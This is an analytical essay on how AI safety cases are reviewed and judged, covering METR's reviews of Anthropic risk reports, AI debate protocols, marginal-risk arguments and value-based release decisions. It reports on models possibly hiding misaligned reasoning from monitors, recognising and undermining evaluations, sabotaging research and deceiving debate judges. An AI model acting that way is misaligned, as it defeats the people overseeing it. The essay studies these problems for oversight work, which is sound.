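METR had been reviewing Anthropic's arguments for a year before it got this access. The first exchange concerned sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and an internal review for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also completed a checklist of assumptions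 that METR expected its assessment to depend on, for example that nobody had penalised the model during training for writing down misaligned reasoning.

METR wanted to check these answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistency. It learned more by asking for details about Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model may learn from it to leave its misaligned aims out of the reasoning that monitors read.

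METR still thought that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to conceal misaligned aims or to recognise tests without reasoning about either in writing. But it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the later issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the difference between the two counts.

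METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and raises larger disagreements. One is an actual instance of R2. Anthropic relied on simulated scenarios to show that the model had no dangerous goals, and argued that generating new scenarios for each run largely removed the risk that the model would undermine the test. METR expected that models could recognise the new scenarios as artificial too, and wanted to know how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had failed to catch. Each such miss is evidence of a low detection rate, which weakens any argument based on what the assessment did not find.

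The other disagreement was about how capable the model was. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) notes that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so an answer in that box might mean 1% or 49%. Five of the 16 at first gave some other answer, and four of them changed to the lowest box after Anthropic contacted them. The fifth never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

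METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. On an argument graph, METR undercut Anthropic's argument, then gave another argument for the same claim.

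The second argument relied on months of public use, so it came too late to justify the release. The March review has the same problem, since METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer reporting before release would have had only the weaker evidence. If the company bore the burden of proof, that reviewer might have had to recommend waiting, even though the model later did not cause the feared harm.

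The reviews changed Anthropic's documents. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report in March, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. METR recommends reading its review of the original version, which shows what the company wrote before anyone had objected. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR dropped several objections after seeing the answers. This makes the review more accurate, but other critics have to trust METR's judgement of any answers that aren't in the public report.

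Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, but it let METR say publicly that each review was under way. People would have noticed if one had never come out, which weakens the suspicion that only friendly reviews appeared. The veto could still have made METR more cautious in what it wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the same condition in October and could base their review only on the company's internal report.

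By November, METR was disputing whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A company and its critic can agree on the top-level claim and still disagree about whether to take more precautions now.

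None of these reviews is a risk case. METR challenged the reasoning and the evidence, but in October, March, May and November it accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. In the trial that Clymer and colleagues proposed, one team would instead argue as strongly as it can that the model is dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes somewhat closer to this, because METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rather than reviewing a company's work.

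### When the argument is too long to read

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, two of which have four subclaims each, and devotes more than sixty pages to them. A determined reader can still get through that, but if AI systems start writing safety cases, the documents could become far too large for any judge to check.

Suppose the top-level claim divides into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and so on for four levels. The tree ends in 10,000 leaves, each resting on a piece of evidence. At ten minutes a leaf, a judge would need about ten months of full-time work to read them all. If only one leaf were bad, a judge who read 100 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

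Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a shortcut in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the judge follows one path down the tree. The company's system lists the ten subclaims that support the top-level claim. The critic must name one that is false, or explain why the ten together do not support the claim. The company's system then divides the disputed subclaim into ten, and the critic chooses again. After four steps they reach one leaf, perhaps a transcript of a single test, and the judge decides which system is right about it.

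The judge has read almost none of the case, but the critic chose which path to follow. A capable critic will steer towards any flaw, so if the critic's best path ends in sound evidence, the rest of the tree is probably sound too. In an idealised debate, with perfect players and a judge limited to quick checks, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a single unchallenged adviser can help the same judge settle only questions in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels, was 59.4% accurate without debate and 88.9% accurate when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels.

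For the honest side to win, a false claim must always have a false subclaim or a bad inference somewhere beneath it, and the critic must be able to find it. The company's system must not be able to change its earlier answers when the critic gets close to the error. The two systems must also compete, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model that prioritizes deceiving the judge over winning the debate. Finally, the judge must decide the last step correctly. Because that decision settles the debate, a judge who gets 10% of such steps wrong will get 10% of the verdicts wrong, however carefully the debaters argued the earlier steps.

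### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano showed in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that the critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this into ten claims, each that a different range of candidates contains no factor. The critic knows that one of the ten is false but can only guess which. The debater then divides the range the critic picks into ten again, and after about 300 rounds the judge tests a single candidate. That candidate almost certainly does not divide the number, so the critic loses even though it was right that the number is not prime.

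The dishonest debater does not need to know where the factor is either. A company could therefore present a flawed safety case in good faith. If exactly one of the 10,000 leaves is false and nobody knows which, each leaf is 99.99% likely to be true, so every claim the judge examines will look almost certainly true even though the top-level claim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate between two systems. The prover divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability and does not have to identify a false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. This is better than letting the critic win by saying "there is a flaw somewhere", because a critic could say that about a sound argument too.

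In the example of the large number, the estimator might give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the estimates are treated as independent, the probability that none of the ranges contains a factor is only about 35%, so the prover has not established its claim. To do better, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

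The most demanding assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 100 necessary steps is unstable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%, yet an error of one percentage point on a single step is too small for the prover to expose. An argument from three independent safeguards, any one of which is enough, is more stable. If each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%, and at 89% each it is still almost 99.9%. Under this protocol, a true safety claim could lose because its only known proof is long and unstable. A developer would have to look for an argument that tolerates small errors, which is good practice but may not always be possible.

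### Debate as part of a safety case, and how well judges do

A developer can also use debate to train a model instead of to judge a document. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and two colleagues, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The safety case makes four main claims: that training has made the agent good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors.

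The argument depends most on the second claim, which has the least support. That claim requires a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy, and training that explores widely enough for the agent to discover this. The sketch presents both as open research problems. The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A few false results among thousands of experiments may do little damage, but an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action would need a different safety case.

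Experiments with judged debates have given mixed but mostly encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, though the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% without the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate consistently beat advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

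People with strong opinions are a harder test of debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 10% over a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. A regulator who already distrusts or admires a company might likewise get less from a debate than an open-minded regulator.

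An accuracy of 88% is impressive for judges who have not read the story, but about one verdict in eight was still wrong. The questions had known answers and the debates were short, so the results are only weak evidence of how well debate would work on an argument tree with 10,000 leaves or a flaw that neither side can locate.

### Exploiting the format

Either side can submit more material than the judge has time to review. A company can submit thousands of pages, and a critic can attach 400 doubts that each take two hours to answer. A better rule than a cap on length would make each side name the few pieces of evidence on which its conclusion depends and say what result would change its mind. A cap would limit both sides' submissions, but it might also exclude the one objection that mattered. In 2025, METR recommended almost exactly this kind of disclosure to Anthropic, asking it to state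 in the report which evidence was critical. The critic would rank its doubts in the same way, and could replace one on its short list whenever it found a more serious one. The judge would then spend most of the time on disputes that could change the verdict.

Selective disclosure is harder to police, because the judge cannot see what is missing. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers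 how to go faster, and so increase the risks.

That is a plausible reason to keep the details from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from a judge who has promised secrecy. When only the reviewer sees the evidence, METR follows the useful rule of saying whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material. It has also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Courts can go further and infer that evidence was unfavourable if one side withholds it without a good reason. A regulator could treat a missing test log the same way, which would remove most of the benefit of hiding it.

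Critics can be selective too. A red team that reports one successful jailbreak and leaves out 400 failed attempts misleads the judge, even though its report is true. Critics should therefore have to report every attempt, just as a company should report every round of tests. Both should register their tests before running them.

The remaining advantage is skill at persuasion, which either side can now get from AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Ruling on a safety case is very different from giving to charity, and a specialist judge with weeks to decide may be harder to sway than a donor. But a company whose best model drafts its safety case could still have a large advantage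 over a reviewer who writes without AI help, even if the reviewer is right.

Persuasive skill does less harm when both sides have it. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because a skilled debater can find more support for a true answer. The opposing team should therefore be able to use the same model as the company, or an equally good one from another developer if it suspects that the company's model would underperform when arguing against the company. Verified quotations also help, since a judge can check a quoted log but not a confident summary of it. A regulator can also test its judges by secretly including disputes whose answers it already knows, giving the wrong side the better writing, and measuring how often the judges choose that side.

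## Values, benefits and the decision to release

A judge can find S well supported and still not know whether the company should release M. S is a claim about risk, but releasing M is an action, and the decision also depends on the benefits, the alternatives, and who suffers if it goes wrong. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain the difference with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. There is only one actual world, so people who disagree about a fact could in principle settle it with more information, and their wishes don't affect the answer. But many futures are possible, and people who agree on every fact may reasonably prefer different ones.

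The philosopher Anthony Kenny gives a simple example. A man has to be in London at 4:15 and the 2:30 train will get him there, so he decides to catch it. The decision could be poor even if both premises are true, because an earlier train might be safer or he might have something better to do that afternoon.

### From circumstances to values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn this kind of reasoning into an argument scheme with five parts. For M, the company might fill it in as follows:

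- *Circumstances*: hospitals and power companies run software with flaws that nobody has found.
- *Action*: the company should release M.
- *Result*: the people who defend those systems will have M.
- *Goal*: they will repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.
- *Value*: lasting security.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values to Walton's earlier schemes for practical reasoning, which justified an action by its goal alone. They did so because two actions may achieve the same goal, and the goal then gives no reason to prefer one of them.

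The scheme has seventeen critical questions. Some are about facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated result, and whether that result would achieve the goal. For example, defenders might use M to find a thousand flaws but have enough staff to repair only fifty. Other questions are about the choice, such as whether there is another way to promote the same value, whether the action would have side effects that damage this value or a different one, and whether it would rule out some other worthwhile action. The seventeenth question, added later, is whether other people's actions could change the result.

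A safety case mostly addresses the question about side effects. Even a perfect safety case for M would not show that defenders would use M, or that the company had no safer way to help them.

### Two audiences with the same facts

In Dung's theory, an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives each argument a value and defines an audience by how it ranks the values. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments promote the same value. Bench-Capon has in mind disputes such as whether to raise taxes to promote equality or lower them to promote enterprise, where each side may accept the other's predictions and think both aims are good.

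Two arguments about M conflict in the same way:

- D: the company should let defenders use M, because they will repair their software (lasting security).
- A: the company should keep M to itself, because attackers would use it before defenders finish the repairs (present safety).

D and A attack each other. Suppose a foundation that maintains free software and an association of hospitals both accept a forecast that releasing M would cause a year of extra break-ins and then permanently fewer than today. The foundation ranks lasting security first, so A's attack on D fails and the foundation favours release. The hospitals rank present safety first, because patients harmed during that year gain nothing from better software later. For them, D's attack on A fails, and they favour holding M back. Neither audience has made a mistake of fact or logic, so more test results would not resolve their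 disagreement.

The company now adds a third argument, L, that attackers will not have M if only vetted defenders get access. L promotes present safety and attacks A. For the hospitals, L defeats A because both promote the same value, so D survives. The foundation already accepted D. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it survives under every ranking of the values, as D and L now do.

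| Arguments on the graph | Lasting security ranked first | Present safety ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| D and A | D survives: release | A survives: hold back |
| D, A and L | D and L survive: limited release | D and L survive: limited release |
| D, A, L and F | D and F survive: release | A and F survive: hold back |

Bench-Capon's own example has the same structure. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house to save his life. Someone objects that he has violated her property rights, and the reply is that he will compensate her. Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it, whether an audience ranks life or property first.

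Arguments that are acceptable under every ranking of the values are useful because the two sides can act on them without agreeing which value matters more. A regulator who finds such an argument can adopt it and spend the rest of the hearing on questions that depend on the ranking.

F, in the last row of the table, is the factual argument that attackers have stolen a vetted defender's account. Bench-Capon ranks facts above every value, because refusing to accept a fact for the sake of a value is wishful thinking. F therefore defeats L for both audiences, and they again reach different verdicts. If the company replies with a log suggesting that nobody misused the account, the two factual arguments attack each other and neither outranks the other. The hospitals can then believe whichever one suits them. Bench-Capon's remedy is to settle the factual dispute before trying to persuade anyone about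 values. The company and the reviewer should likewise settle what M can do before they argue whether its benefits justify the risk.

The method cannot represent the size of a harm or benefit. An audience that ranks present safety first will treat one possible extra break-in as outweighing the repair of every hospital system in the country. Each argument also promotes only one value, although *Preference-based argumentation* extends the theory to arguments that promote several.

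### What a wrong release would cost

Expected-value reasoning does include amounts. Suppose that releasing M gains 1 unit if M is safe and costs 1,000 units if it is not, while holding it back neither gains nor costs anything. If *p* is the probability that M is safe, the expected value of a release is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000.

This is positive only if *p* is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. At 99%, the company should expect to lose about 9 units. It could therefore answer every objection, meet a demanding proof standard, convince everyone that M is 99% likely to be safe, and still have no good reason to release M.

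Holding M back may also cause a loss, because attackers will eventually find some of the flaws without it. If that loss is 100 units, the expected loss from release only has to be below 100, and the required probability falls to about 90%. The required probability also depends heavily on the loss from a wrong release. If we again assume that holding M back causes no loss, a loss of 100 units from a wrong release requires 99% confidence, and a loss of 10,000 requires 99.99%. It is hard to see how tests of a language model could distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

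This calculation requires a probability, a complete list of options and outcomes, and a single unit for measuring both repaired software and injured patients. An argument graph contains none of these, but it preserves the reasons, which the calculation discards. A board member who sees only "99%" cannot tell whether anyone answered R2, or whether the two main arguments depend on the same red team. The single unit also hides the disagreement about values. The foundation might set the harm of a wrong release at 1,000 and the hospitals at 10,000, and a company that enters its own figure settles that disagreement without disclosing it.

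It makes sense to use the graph first, to find which claims survive and where the values conflict, and then to calculate with each audience's figures. If the calculation comes out against releasing M with every audience's figures, nobody has to agree on a price for an injury. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed version of this idea, Robust Decision Making, which planners for climate change and disasters use to test each option against many plausible futures. The paper describes ordinary cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to price, but adds that all these techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

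Older industries often set a limit on risk instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. A capability is a proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well their targets can defend themselves.

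### The argument that rivals offer the same thing

A company may argue that releasing M adds little risk because attackers can already use a rival's model. This argument concerns *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from some baseline, and is an answer to the seventeenth critical question, about what other people will do. It can change the decision, because if the company attributes 990 of the 1,000 units of harm to its rivals, the confidence it needs to release M falls from 99.9% to about 91%.

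Measuring risk against a baseline is often sensible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but says the increase must be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends the approach for models that anyone can download, but acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow.

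Using competitors as the baseline is more doubtful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

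To use this argument honestly, a company must know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, though some of these may be secret. It must also show that a second model would add little harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is true of accidents such as bad health advice, which probably increase with the number of users. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

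Even if the company gets all of this right, there may be no developer that counts most of the total risk as its own. A reader's reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the concept, shows how with a calculation. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points. Together they add less than 9 points by this count, which leaves about 80 points that no developer counts. If all three stopped, the 89% risk would disappear. The probabilities are invented and very pessimistic, but the gap will appear whenever any one of several developers could cause the same disaster.

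A baseline that moves with the market makes this worse. If each new model may increase successful attacks by 3% over what current models already allow, ten releases can increase them by 34% while each complies with the rule. A company can also make a large increase look small by dividing it into several releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the technology of 2023, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With a fixed baseline, the developer of the tenth model would have to report the full 34%.

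European transport regulators have a similar-sounding rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, but they hold everyone to the standard of good existing systems. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The argument was still formally part of company policy in 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the rewritten policy, Anthropic's risk reports cover both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Reporting overall risk is a good partial answer to the problem of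 risk that nobody is responsible for, because it keeps the total visible, but Anthropic could report that the industry's total risk is unacceptable and still release its model.

Anthropic reasons that the world might become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that the policy sets no requirement a model must meet before release, and that the company both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. Anthropic's reason has some force if the company would make the leading models safer by staying in the race. But that claim about the benefits of its participation needs its own evidence, because a low marginal risk does not establish it.

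### Options between release and refusal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release generally. Anthropic instead gave access to companies in Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws that the model finds in important software. Ball reports in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined. This was close to L in the invented dispute, because defenders got the model before attackers if the restrictions held.

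OpenAI restricted features as well as users. Its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and a programme, Daybreak, through which OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

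The two approaches need different safety cases. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's claim depends mainly on whether its partners are trustworthy and whether anyone could steal the model or a partner's account. For the public version of Astra, OpenAI's claim depends on how well its safeguards recognise dangerous requests. A defender and an attacker may both ask the model to find a flaw in the same program, so a strict filter will also turn away some defenders.

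Adding a middle option changes the calculation for M too. Suppose a limited release gains 0.6 units if M is safe and loses 20 if it isn't, while a general release still gains 1 or loses 1,000. The limited release is better than holding M back once *p* exceeds about 97.1%. But a general release now has to be better than the limited one, which requires a probability of about 99.96% instead of 99.9%. At 99%, a company should choose the limited release if it has that option and hold M back otherwise. A reviewer who compares a general release only with holding M back therefore overlooks the limited release, which is the stronger alternative.

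Companies also learn from a limited release, but the lessons may not apply to a wider one. If a hundred vetted banks use M for six months without an attack, the company has good evidence about how vetted banks use M but little about how people who want to break into banks would use it, because nobody in the trial was trying to cause harm. Before widening access, the company would need to test its safeguards against people who are trying to misuse M.

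Limiting access also faces an objection not covered by D or A. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers may not be on the access list, which would leave them unprepared for attackers who develop similar tools. This objection, E, has the value of fairness and attacks L. An audience that ranks fairness first will reject L, which survived every earlier ranking only because fairness was not among the values ranked. That audience will then favour general release if it ranks lasting security second, and refusal if it ranks present safety second.

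### Weighing safety with other ethical aims

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should include considerations such as fairness in the safety case itself. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Arguments about the AI models inside a system support an argument about the whole system in its setting, which supports an ethical argument at the top. The ethical argument draws on four principles from medical ethics, all supported by transparency: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice.

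In the justice argument, the developer must defend the trade-offs. The main claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. The developer must show that no group bears an unacceptable combination, such as risk without benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The people affected, or representatives such as regulators, should be able to understand and accept the trade-offs.

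Habli and colleagues discuss a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. The robot has to monitor users while they are partly undressed, and a remote support team can check on the robot's condition. More monitoring may prevent injuries, so a developer who considers only injuries would monitor as much as possible, even though this intrudes further on privacy.

The BIG argument differs most clearly from expected value in requiring fair distribution. If a million software users gain 1 unit each from a release and 1,000 hospital patients lose 500 units each, the net gain is 500,000 units. Under the BIG argument, the developer would still have to explain why those patients should bear the loss, and might have to pay for better defences at their hospitals before going ahead.

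If a safety case includes benefits, a developer with weak evidence about risk could point to valuable uses and describe the gap in evidence as a trade-off. Goemans and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the acceptable level of risk out of their template. The BIG argument's separate modules offer some protection, provided reviewers assess the evidence about harm before reading the argument about benefits. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge a shortage of practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

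### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

An engineer can estimate how likely M is to help attackers, but has no special authority on how many break-ins are worth a year of faster repairs. A company has the authority to risk its own money. Ziosi and colleagues describe one standard technique, risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. That is the wrong measure for M, because the company could easily survive an attack that closed a hospital.

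In their work on value-based argument, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion from deliberation. In persuasion, the listener's ranking of values determines what counts as a good argument. In deliberation, no party may impose a ranking, and one purpose is to find one that all can accept. When a company presents a safety case to its own board, it is trying to persuade the board, so the board's values determine the result. A public decision about acceptable risk should be closer to deliberation.

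Atkinson and Bench-Capon also describe PARMENIDES, software that presented a government policy in the five parts of their scheme and let members of the public challenge each part. The government could then distinguish people who doubted its facts from people who rejected its aims. In their example of speed cameras, a government that cannot afford to educate drivers installs cameras if it ranks saving lives above privacy, and does nothing if it ranks privacy higher. A consultation on M could separate objections in the same way. The company would then answer factual doubts with evidence and leave disagreements about values to whoever has the authority to settle them.

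Nobody agrees on who that should be. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input, including panels drawn from several stakeholder groups. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a licensing body would concentrate too much power and could not cover every risk. He prefers transparency laws, government testing for national-security risks, and private organisations that check companies' safety claims. These organisations can check whether a company's safeguards work as described, but someone must still decide whether the safeguards are enough. At Anthropic, the Trust approves some of these decisions, and since April 2026 Anthropic has also let it approve the choice of outside reviewers. Hospital patients had no say in choosing the Trust, though it does act as a check on the company's managers.

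An accountable public body is the better choice to set the limit on risks that fall mainly on people outside the company, and it should do so before it sees the safety case for a particular model. A limit set afterwards is easy to adjust to make the model pass or fail. Even a public body would not give everyone a voice, because attackers can use a model released in one country against hospitals in another, and the patients there have no vote in the country that accepted the risk.
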